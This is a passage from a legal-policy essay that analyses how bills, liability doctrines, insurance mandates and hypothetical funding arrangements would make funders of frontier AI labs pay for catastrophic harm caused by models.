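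Little of this was left in the bill the Senate passed. The Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2026) describes a sentence forbidding the use of corporate protections to evade responsibility for direct harm, and another providing that nothing in the section creates or expands civil liability, which undoes most of that prohibition.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, still opposed the bill. Its *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026) warned of "unlimited damages" and argued that companies need to limit liability by contract to keep their insurance. The warning about damages seems inconsistent with the sentence about civil liability, although separate provisions on companion chatbots did create a new right to sue. A House committee voted against the bill on 12 May, six days after the Senate passed it, according to FastDemocracy's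 *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) reports that the state's broader AI bills all died when the session ended, and attributes this to pressure from the Trump administration and fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money.

An Ohio bill would use the same list to protect parents. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a parent would have no veil-piercing liability for breaches of the bill unless the claimant proved one of the three triggers that would have allowed claimants to reach the parent in Missouri. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists the last committee hearing as 13 November 2025.

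Even without the triggers, HB 1769 would have reached the licensing funder in part, because it treated anyone who deployed an AI system as an "owner" and made owners responsible for harm from the systems they employed. The funder would have been responsible for people injured through its own service, but not for those injured by a copy that the nonprofit had given to someone else.

### Day-to-day authority over the model

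In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for states in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026). The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as an event that kills 100 people or seriously injures 500. Victims could sue without proving carelessness or a defect. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that such proof is an impossible burden when only a few labs have the evidence.

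This bill defines a developer as a person that "conducted or directed" a training run above a threshold, provisionally 10^26 operations, and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The definition extends to companies that control the developer, but only if they do so through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. Passive investors, lenders, licensors and individual board members are not developers. The bill exempts accredited universities, but a university that trained the model itself would be its developer and lose the exemption.

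This rule is close to the one the Supreme Court set in *Orleans* and *Bestfoods*, and has the same weakness. A parent could give its subsidiary $5 million, approve a yearly budget and otherwise stay out of its operations. The victims would easily win against the subsidiary but collect almost nothing, because the bill does not require a developer to have capital or insurance.

The strongest objections to making companies liable for funding alone are that investors would stop funding labs, and that a company that takes no part in a lab's decisions cannot make them safer. These are convincing for a shareholder with 2 per cent, but a sole parent decides how much money its subsidiary has, and therefore how much the subsidiary stands to lose from a disaster.

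The bill has a second problem, in a clause meant to stop developers from pushing liability onto their customers. The clause cancels any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer. Liability insurance does this, and although a court would probably not cancel insurance policies, the clause has no exception for them. It would also cancel a funder's promise to cover the losses of a lab it funded, a promise that victims would want the funder to keep.

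The licensing funder would usually escape liability, because the bill exempts companies that only distribute or deploy a model. But if the funder had written the specification and ordered the training run, victims could argue that it "directed" the training and now maintains the model on its servers.

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill, is more likely to reach the funder. It treats frontier models as products and makes distributors and deployers jointly liable with the developer for a defective model, to the extent that their own conduct helped cause the harm. Victims could collect from the funder because it sold access to the model. LawAI, a legal research institute, has also recommended that Congress adopt joint liability for AI harms.

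A small business that built a service on the same model could also be sued, and its right to seek contribution from the developer would be worthless if the developer had no assets. The requirement that a business's own conduct contributed to the harm would protect some of these businesses. No legislature appears to have introduced either of the Institute's bills.

### Whoever uses the model when the developer cannot pay

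Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a federal bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in September 2025. Under the bill, a deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system, could be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The court would have to drop the deployer from the case if the developer is taking part and can pay, unless the deployer did something wrong itself.

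This rule fits the licensing funder's case almost perfectly. The victims would need to show only that the funder operated the model and that the nonprofit could not pay, not that the funder held shares or board seats or had control. The funder would also have a reason to choose a lab with enough money or insurance, since the funder would then be dropped from the lawsuit.

But a dentist whose booking system runs on the model is also a deployer, and so is someone who uses the model at home. The bill does not limit the substitute liability to deployers that paid for the training or knew about the developer's finances. Product law has a similar rule. Many states let a shop out of a lawsuit over a defective product unless the manufacturer is insolvent or out of reach. One reason to keep the shop liable in those cases is that it can choose its suppliers, while the injured customer usually cannot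 investigate them. That reason supports holding a large exclusive licensee liable, but only weakly supports doing the same to the dentist.

The deployer stands in when the developer is "not a party" to the case, so a funder might argue that it owes nothing if the nonprofit appears in court with its $5 million. But the rule on dropping deployers suggests otherwise, since it keeps them in the case when the developer could not pay a likely judgment.

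The AI LEAD Act also counts anyone who "owns" an AI system as a developer. A parent that took the weights from its training subsidiary would therefore be liable as a developer if the design was careless or defective, but one that owned only the subsidiary's shares would not own the system.

As of June 2026, BillTrack50 showed no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. The table shows how this bill and the others would apply to three kinds of backer, assuming the rest of the victims' case succeeds.

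| Bill | Parent that left an underfunded subsidiary alone | Parent that directed the training day to day | Licensing funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Liable if the structure was unreasonable | Liable if the structure was unreasonable | Probably not liable |
| HB 1769 | Liable if the underfunding was deliberate | Liable if it also used the structure as a shield | Liable for harm through its own service |
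| Strict liability model bill | Not liable | Liable | Liable only if it directed the training |
| Product liability model bill | Not liable unless it distributes or uses the model | Liable | Liable if its conduct helped cause the harm |
| AI LEAD Act | Not liable unless it owns or uses the model | Probably liable as a developer | Liable if the trainer cannot pay |

Congress has newer proposals. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy wanted to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Whether either bill reaches a backer depends on who counts as a developer or operator. Senate negotiators have also drafted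 a duty of care for AI companies that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the Senate bill passed, a state might never get to test a clause like Missouri's.

### Making shareholders pay in proportion

Some older proposals would apply to every industry. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that shareholders should lose their limited liability when a company injures people. Each shareholder would owe a portion of the unpaid damages in proportion to its stake in the company. Limited liability would still protect shareholders from lenders and other creditors who had chosen to deal with the company.

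If a training company with $5 million caused $1 billion of harm, its shareholders would owe the remaining $995 million in proportion to their holdings. A sole parent would pay all of it, an investor with 27 per cent would pay about $269 million, and one with 1 per cent would pay just under $10 million. Nobody would have to prove that the parent had abused the corporate form. Because no investor would pay for the others, the value of a share would not depend on who held the rest.

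Critics doubted that victims could collect, since they might have to pursue thousands of shareholders in many countries. The law professor Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that shares would end up with owners whom courts could not reach. These are serious objections for a listed company, but a wholly owned subsidiary has one shareholder, which is usually rich and easy to find. There is also some precedent in California, which made shareholders pay a proportionate part of company debts until 1931. The economist Mark Weinstein later found no sign that share prices changed when the rule ended.

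Under a rule that applied only to shareholders, a funder with a licence instead of shares would owe nothing. Nor would the rule reach a nonprofit's funders, because nonprofits have no shares. Google held a convertible note in Character.AI instead of shares. Such a rule would encourage more funders to use loans, licences and nonprofit labs.

### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could avoid the need to find a responsible backer by forbidding anyone to train or release a frontier model without insurance or a bond. Federal rules require this kind of coverage of trucking companies, and Texas required it of oil drillers, with good results.

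Suppose the law required $500 million of insurance cover. In the earlier example, safety work cuts the chance of a disaster from 4 per cent to 2 or 1 per cent. The premium would have to be at least the chance of disaster multiplied by $500 million.

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Minimum premium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $20 million | $20 million |
| $1 million | 2% | $10 million | $11 million |
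| $5 million | 1% | $5 million | $10 million |

The lab with $5 million did no safety work without insurance, but once it is insured, its cheapest choice is to do the full $5 million of safety work. The lab cannot afford the $10 million, so whoever pays for the training has to add it to the budget. The rule would therefore reach the licensing funder without proof that the funder is tied to the lab.

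This depends on insurers being able to tell careful labs from careless ones. If they charged both the same premium, a lab would save money by skipping safety work. Insurers have no record of past AI disasters to base premiums on, and Tsalidis warns of failures too large for any insurer to cover.

Insurers faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when they had no accident record. They formed pools that offered $60 million of cover for each reactor, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million from the government. A policy can be useful without covering the worst case. Cover of $500 million would pay half of the losses in the example, while the lab's own money would pay half of one per cent. Victims would still have to pursue the funder for the rest.

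### One party named in advance

Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, and victims generally cannot sue the companies that designed or supplied the reactor. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator must carry insurance, and countries may cap its liability. The United States gets a similar result through insurance that covers whoever is liable. After a serious accident, all reactor owners would also pay into a shared fund, bringing the total available to roughly $16 billion.

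In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed that frontier developers alone be liable for catastrophes, without proof of fault and up to a limit, and that they be required to insure against them. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would not have to cover the same disaster separately for the lab, its cloud supplier and its customers.

Making one party exclusively liable could be the most generous rule for a funder, because everyone else becomes immune. If the law named the trainer, the licensing funder would be protected from claims like those Garcia brought against Google, and from claims that it had been careless itself. India did not give nuclear suppliers full immunity. Its 2010 liability law let plant operators recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused an accident, and foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell there.

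Defenders of channelling can answer that the immunity depends on financial cover. A nuclear operator cannot run a plant without proof of cover, and suppliers help to pay for it through their contracts. Similarly, an AI funder would gain immunity only if its lab had real cover. This arrangement is fair to victims if the required cover is large compared with the likely harm. If a lab had $500 million of cover and caused $1 billion of harm, victims could not claim the remaining $500 million from a funder that could have paid it.

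Legislators could instead put liability on the company that sells the model to the public. In the example, the licensing funder would then bear all of it. Its lawyers would probably suggest that the nonprofit sell the model itself and send the funder most of the revenue.

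## Which ties should make the funder liable?

If the nonprofit sold the model itself and sent the funder most of the revenue, the contracts would be different, but the funder would still have paid for the training and would still be earning money from the model. Lawyers can rearrange most ties in this way, for example by replacing shares with a licence or a director with an adviser. A liability rule will therefore work best if it depends on things a funder is unwilling to give up, such as a say in what the model does or the income from it.

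### Nine ties and six kinds of claim

The table shows how much each tie helps a victim under the theories courts already use. Veil piercing includes single-enterprise claims. Product liability covers sellers, makers of components and companies that play a large part in bringing a product to market, as Shell did with its plumbing system. The last column covers who counts as a developer under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those laws don't compensate victims, but they require developers to produce records.

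| Tie | Veil piercing | Agency | Funder's own negligence | Product liability | Aiding and abetting | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless it forced cuts to safety | Some | Some | Some, if it paid for the particular run |
| Computing power | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Some | Some, if tailored to the lab | Some |
| Seconded staff | Some | A lot, if they take the funder's orders | A lot, if they take the funder's orders | Some | Some | Nothing |
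| Choice of data and goals | Some | A lot | A lot | A lot | Some | A lot |
| Veto over release | Nothing | Some | A lot, if it approved a known danger | A lot | Some | Nothing |
| Custody of the weights | A lot, if it took them for nothing | Some | Some | Some | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exclusive or early access | Some, if it paid nothing | Some | Some | A lot | Some | Nothing |
| Board seats | Some | Some | Nothing | Nothing | Some | Some, if they are a majority |
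| Promise to cover the lab's losses | Helps the funder | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Funding is the most obvious tie but one of the least useful to a victim. Diamond kept its mining subsidiary in business with about $45 million of loans, and the federal government fully funded the Ohio charity in *Orleans*, but neither had to pay. Funding matters in product liability only because it can be evidence that the model would not have reached the public without the funder.

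The same is true of chips, although Megan Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, has emphasized them more. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, he called it "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying the infrastructure behind Character.AI. But Judge Conway's order relied on the allegation that Google had also contributed the model.

Board seats are easy to find in public records, but they rarely help show that a funder is liable, because courts presume that directors act for the company on whose board they sit. A funder's choice of data and goals matters under every theory of liability because it concerns the model, and most harm from a model will start with its training or the decision to release it.

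A funder's promise to pay the lab's damages is the only tie in the table that can protect the funder, because the lab can then pay its victims and a court has less reason to find an injustice. A promise by a lab with $5 million to cover its funder's losses is worth almost nothing to either of them.

### Five funders and the same disaster

In each of these hypothetical cases, a frontier model causes $1 billion of harm, spread evenly across 10,000 people, because whoever chose the training data ignored an obvious danger in it. The victims can prove that the training was careless, and the funder can afford to pay. The odds are rough estimates based on court decisions, since no AI developer's funder is known to have lost such a claim at trial.

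In **Case A**, a training subsidiary has $5 million and a $10 million insurance policy. It chooses the data, trains the model and sells access under its own name. Its parent owns all its shares, approves its budget, collects its revenue and sends back enough each month to pay its bills.

The subsidiary and its insurer would pay $15 million, or $1,500 for each victim. To get the other $985 million, the victims would have to pierce the veil. The monthly payments would help them do so in some states. Conway's order cites *MCI v. O'Brien Marketing* (1995), in which a Florida federal court found "complete domination" where a parent's payments essentially let its subsidiary pay bills as they came due. But Florida courts also require improper use of the company. The victims would need evidence that the parent had chosen $5 million to leave them with nothing.

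In California, where judges can consider the fairness of the whole arrangement, the victims might have a one-in-four chance of making the parent pay. That is slightly above the 20 per cent Matheson found for parent companies in general, because this subsidiary had so little capital for such a dangerous business. In Delaware, one in ten seems more realistic. In California, a one-in-four chance of losing $985 million is an expected loss of about $246 million, so the parent would probably offer a substantial settlement.

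The parent would be in a much weaker position if it had sold the model through its own website, because the victims could then sue it as the seller and ignore the subsidiary.

**Case B: a nonprofit with one big customer.** A company provides all of a nonprofit's chips and $45 million of its $50 million budget. In return, the company gets an exclusive licence to the model and sells access to it through its own service. It appoints no directors and gives no instructions about the training. The nonprofit has $5 million.

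Funding 90 per cent of the nonprofit's budget would not make the nonprofit the company's agent, since even 100 per cent was not enough in *Orleans*. The company's exposure comes from the licence, under which it sold the model to the people who were injured, profited from the sales and controlled how the model reached them. These facts come close to meeting the Californian test for liability as a participant in a product's sale, and the victims would not need to show that the company controlled the nonprofit.

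The company could still argue that a model is not a product. If the court agreed, the victims would have to prove negligence, and the company might reply that it had reasonably relied on the nonprofit's safety tests. Allowing for both arguments, the victims have perhaps a two in three chance of winning.

The company in Case B is therefore more likely to be held liable than the parent in Case A, although the parent owns the whole business and can replace its managers at any time. But the licence exposes the company only to claims over its own service. If thieves stole the weights from the nonprofit and used them in a cyberattack, the company would have sold nothing to anyone involved. The victims would have to compare it to Cargill, which financed a grain business, took most of its grain and told it how to operate. The company did not tell the nonprofit how to operate, so the chance of liability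 would fall to about one in five.

In Case C, a company gives a university lab $20 million with no conditions. The lab picks the data, trains the model and publishes the weights for anyone to use. The company almost certainly isn't liable for harm the model causes.

The *Getty* case is the closest comparison. CompVis publicly thanked Stability AI for a "generous compute donation". Stability AI told the court that the investment was speculative and brought it nothing but goodwill. The High Court did not hold Stability AI directly liable for CompVis's release, even though the company had taken part in discussions about the training. A donor that had only sent money would have a stronger defense. It would mainly risk liability if it knew that the lab was about to release a dangerous model and funded it anyway, which could amount to aiding and abetting.

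The university would probably have to pay, and how much the victims get depends on where it is. A private university in most states could owe the full $1 billion. In Massachusetts, if the research served the university's charitable purpose, it would owe at most $20,000 to each claimant, or $200 million in total. A state university in Texas would owe at most $50 for each victim.

**Case D.** The university is the same, but the sponsoring company now chooses the training data, sees the results first and decides whether to release the model.

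Sponsors can get terms like these. Britain's Lambert Toolkit, a set of template contracts for research by universities and companies, includes a contract-research version that gives the sponsor ownership of the results and requires the university to get the sponsor's permission to publish. Early access to results is even more common. Universities often give sponsors a month or two to read draft papers and apply for patents. Early access alone is harmless, but here it would help prove that the sponsor knew of the danger before it approved the release.

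The victims could sue the sponsor for choosing dangerous data and releasing the model, without proving that the university was its agent. Amgen could point to federal rules that made the doctors responsible for their patients, but no similar rules make a university responsible for a model that its sponsor designed. If the emails show that the sponsor made the decisions, the victims have perhaps a three-in-four chance of winning. The main remaining doubt is whether a court would hold that the sponsor owed a duty to strangers.

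The murder-suicide case against OpenAI and Microsoft may test whether approving a model's release makes a funder liable. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o through a joint Deployment Safety Board. That allegation remains unproven. Collins and colleagues report that the complaint also names twenty unidentified OpenAI employees and investors as defendants. A California court later consolidated the case with about a dozen others, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that the ChatGPT product liability cases from several counties will be heard together in San Francisco.

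The victims might not recover the full $1 billion even if they win against the sponsor. In Florida, a jury can assign part of the blame to someone who is not in the lawsuit, and the victims cannot collect that part from anyone else. If the university were immune and the jury assigned it 40 per cent of the blame, the sponsor would owe $600 million.

**Case E: a consortium of six.** Six companies each give $10 million to a joint nonprofit, which trains a model that only the six may use. A committee with one representative from each company decides by majority vote. No company leads the group, and the nonprofit has $5 million.

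Someone injured by a member's own product could sue that member as the seller, with about the same odds as in Case B. Making any member pay for harm that happened some other way, such as through theft of the weights, is much harder. The companies would deny being in a joint venture, because each uses the model in its own business and they share no profits. Each would also point out that it had only one vote in six.

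Because the consortium is a nonprofit corporation, courts would presume that the committee members voted on the nonprofit's behalf. If the companies had only signed a contract with each other, there would be no separate entity to act for, and each company's vote would be its own act. The victims might have a one-in-ten chance of winning against the nonprofit's members, and perhaps one in three if the consortium were only a contract.

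The victims could also cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses who had looked after him to explain what had happened. The consortium's members likewise know which of them proposed the data, while the victims do not. But every defendant in *Ybarra* had been responsible for the patient's care, and a company that only sent money would argue it had no such role.

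| Case | Who probably pays | Theory | Victims' chance against the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: subsidiary | The subsidiary and its insurer, then the parent in a settlement | Veil piercing | One in ten to one in four |
| B: exclusive licensee | The licensee | Liability as seller | Two in three, or one in five if the harm did not come through its service |
| C: donor | The university, sometimes up to a low limit | The university's own negligence | Close to zero |
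| D: directing sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor's own negligence | Three in four with good records |
| E: consortium | The member whose product did the harm | Liability as seller | Two in three, or one in ten if the harm did not come through a member's product |

### What should be enough

The results for the donor and the directing sponsor seem right, because the sponsor made the decisions that led to the harm and the donor had no part in them. The results are worse in the other three cases, where victims may get almost nothing even though one or more rich companies paid for the model and kept its benefits.

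Three things should each be enough to make a funder fully liable:

- choosing the data, goals or safety measures that caused the harm
- deciding to release the model
- selling the model or running it as a service.

In each case the funder could have prevented the harm by acting differently, and courts have mostly accepted this. But the funder's choice must be connected to the harm. A sponsor that only asked for the model to be better at Portuguese should not be liable for the lab's failure to protect the weights from theft.

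Other ties should count only in combination. A company should have to pay whatever damages the trainer cannot if it receives most of the model's value and also either owns the trainer or supplied most of the money or chips for the training. A company that funds the work and receives most of the value has ordered a product for itself, and by setting the budget it has decided how much money will be available to compensate anyone the product injures. A company that receives most of the value without funding the work is a customer and will already be liable for what it sells, while one that funds the work and gets nothing special in return is a donor.

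The EU copyright test that German courts applied to LAION also combines two ties, decisive influence over the research body and preferential access to its results. A liability test would be better with funding in place of influence, because funding is easier to measure and harder to conceal.

"Value" would have to include income as well as access. Otherwise the funder could avoid liability by letting the nonprofit sell the model and taking 80 per cent of the revenue. Companies that share a model only among themselves would count as one funder, and each would pay in proportion to its contribution. In Case E, each of the six would owe about $166 million of the missing $995 million.

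The funder would owe only the part of a court judgment against the trainer that the trainer could not pay. If the trainer had taken reasonable care and the law required no more, neither would owe anything. Ramakrishnan argues for keeping this reasonable-care defence, citing Shavell's work on judgment-proof companies.

In his example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Spending $50 million instead cuts it to 0.5 per cent, and spending $200 million cuts it to 0.1 per cent. If the developer has to pay regardless of how careful it was, it can lose only its $5 billion. Including expected losses, the three programmes would then cost it $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so it would choose the basic one. A developer that could escape liability by being careful has a reason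 to spend more.

A funder worth $1 trillion that had to pay the shortfall would want the $200 million programme under either rule, because its total expected cost would be about $400 million, compared with about $2 billion with the basic programme.

Some ties should never make a funder liable, however extensive they are: money, chips on ordinary commercial terms, a minority of board seats, seconded staff who take the lab's orders, and early access to a draft. A promise to cover the lab's losses shouldn't either, because it gets victims paid, and treating it as evidence of control would discourage funders from making it.

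Under this rule, the parent in Case A would owe $985 million without having deceived anyone or misused the subsidiary, an outcome limited liability normally prevents. Judges in Texas could not adopt the rule after *Gladstrong*, and judges elsewhere should probably leave it to legislatures too. The case for an exception is that the victims never agreed to deal with a company that could not pay them, and that the parent could have avoided most of the cost by buying its subsidiary proper insurance. An exception limited to injuries from frontier models would not change the position of lenders, suppliers or small businesses.

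### Would donors and universities lose their funding?

Fear of liability can drive away a supplier that has done nothing wrong. Vitek, a Texas company, made jaw implants containing a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. Many broke down, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all of the cases but spent millions of dollars defending them, and it soon stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Makers of unrelated medical devices then had trouble finding materials.

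A university donor might react in the same way. A rule under which donors always win in the end would not reassure a foundation that expected years of litigation first. Congress dealt with this problem for suppliers of implant materials in the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which lets them ask for dismissal at the start of a case and largely stops the exchange of evidence while the judge decides. In 1996, it had also protected people who donate food to charities in good faith from liability, unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm.

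Donors to AI research could get a similar early dismissal. A donor would file the gift agreement and a sworn statement of what it paid and received, and the judge would dismiss the claim unless the victims had evidence that the gift was a disguised order. Victims rarely have such evidence at the start, so a fair compromise would be to allow them a short, narrow search for it, like the 90 days Conway gave Garcia to gather evidence about the founders of Character.AI. The donor would still pay some legal fees.

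The rule should have little effect on universities, because it would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and few universities train those. Sponsors that want an exclusive model would have to pay for insurance. If $500 million of cover cost $5 million, as in the earlier insurance example, it would add 10 per cent to the cost of a $50 million project. Some of those sponsors would withdraw, and others might switch to unrestricted gifts, which many researchers would prefer. Nobody has measured how AI funders respond to liability, so the size of either effect is a guess.

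### Would funders stop checking for danger?

Ramakrishnan thinks liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. A company can present its tests as proof of care, but the test records can also show that it knew about a risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and other dangerous products have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators often require them to test. He thinks AI companies face less regulatory pressure to test, and he concludes that the government should oversee testing before anyone is hurt.

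The problem is worse for a funder, because it can usually avoid responsibility by staying out of the lab. The model bill published by Tsalidis shows how a careless definition could encourage this. It exempts cloud companies only if they do not "direct or materially shape" the design, training, evaluation or release of a model. A cloud company that insisted on an extra safety test before release might lose the exemption.

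Pollution law once had a similar fault. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could owe clean-up costs if it was merely able to influence how a borrower handled its waste. Lenders objected, and in 1996 Congress changed the statute. A lender is now liable only if it takes part in managing the site, and it can inspect the site or demand a clean-up without becoming liable. AI laws could likewise provide that testing a model, asking for more safeguards or blocking a release never counts as control, while ordering a developer to skip a test or remove a filter still does.

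This would not fully protect a funder that looked at the test results and approved the release anyway, as Microsoft allegedly did. If funders can be liable for approving a release but not for staying uninformed, they will give up their seats on release boards. Making the main beneficiary pay the shortfall whether or not it was involved removes most of the incentive to leave.

Suppose the licensee in Case B can supervise the nonprofit's safety work for $2 million a year, which would cut the annual chance of a disaster from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. Suppose also that, under a rule based purely on control, a court would hold a passive licensee liable one time in ten and a supervising licensee six times in ten. A liable licensee would owe the $995 million that the nonprofit cannot pay.

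| Rule | Licensee's choice | Chance of disaster | Chance it has to pay | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it had control | Stays out | 4% | 10% | $4.0 million |
| Liable only if it had control | Supervises | 2% | 60% | $13.9 million |
| Pays the shortfall in any case | Stays out | 4% | 100% | $39.8 million |
| Pays the shortfall in any case | Supervises | 2% | 100% | $21.9 million |

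Under the control rule, the licensee saves almost $10 million by not supervising, which makes the disaster twice as likely. Under the shortfall rule, it saves about $18 million by supervising. The figures are invented, but under the control rule the licensee would choose not to supervise whenever supervision raised its chance of having to pay by more than it lowered the chance of a disaster.

The shortfall rule does nothing for funders that receive only a small part of a model's value. They would have to rely on the protection for safety work, and a cautious lawyer might still tell them not to ask about the test results. Government inspection would work better for them. Congress has protected hospitals' confidential reports of medical errors from use in lawsuits, which makes it safer for hospitals to study their mistakes. Extending that protection to AI test results would encourage testing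 but deprive victims of some of their best evidence.

### Can victims prove who was in control?

In *Getty*, the judge had little evidence. The two sides had agreed that Stability AI should look for documents on who was responsible for publishing the first version, and Getty relied on a few emails, chat messages and public announcements. One later chat suggested that Stability AI had done more than pay for the servers, but did not show how much more.

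Vencu, an employee who had provided computing services to the research teams, took part in several of the conversations but did not testify. The High Court of Justice accepted that he would no doubt have had relevant evidence about the training. But it refused to hold his absence against Stability AI, because Getty had not first made out a case on the documents. A claimant who lacks evidence may therefore get no help from the fact that the defendant has it.

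Kneschke had the same trouble with LAION, and his case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.* Even American claimants may have to wait for documents. The Adams lawsuit alleged that OpenAI had declined to give Adams's estate the full history of her son's chats, according to Collins and colleagues.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts make it easier to prove carelessness when a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The jury could infer that the developer was careless, or the developer could have to prove that it was not. That would help victims against the trainer, but they still would not know who had chosen the data. A court could extend the idea to a funder that supplied most of the money or chips and received special access, requiring it to produce its agreements and explain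 who made the main decisions. The funder would have these records or know who does. It could find it hard to prove that it did not give an order, so it should only have to explain, and the victims should still have to persuade the jury.

Legislatures could also require every frontier developer to record who paid for a training run, who approved the dataset and who authorised the release, and to keep the record for ten years. If a developer or funder destroyed the record, the court could presume that the funder had made the decisions. Honest labs already keep most of this information to run their projects. A lab could falsify the record, but it would have to persuade several people in two organisations to go along with it.

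The shortfall rule needs much less evidence than any claim based on control. Victims would have to find the licence, the budget and the insurance policy, which are formal documents that accountants and insurers also see. Private side agreements could still hide the real division of revenue, but payments appear in bank records and tax returns, while an instruction about training data may exist only in a phone call.
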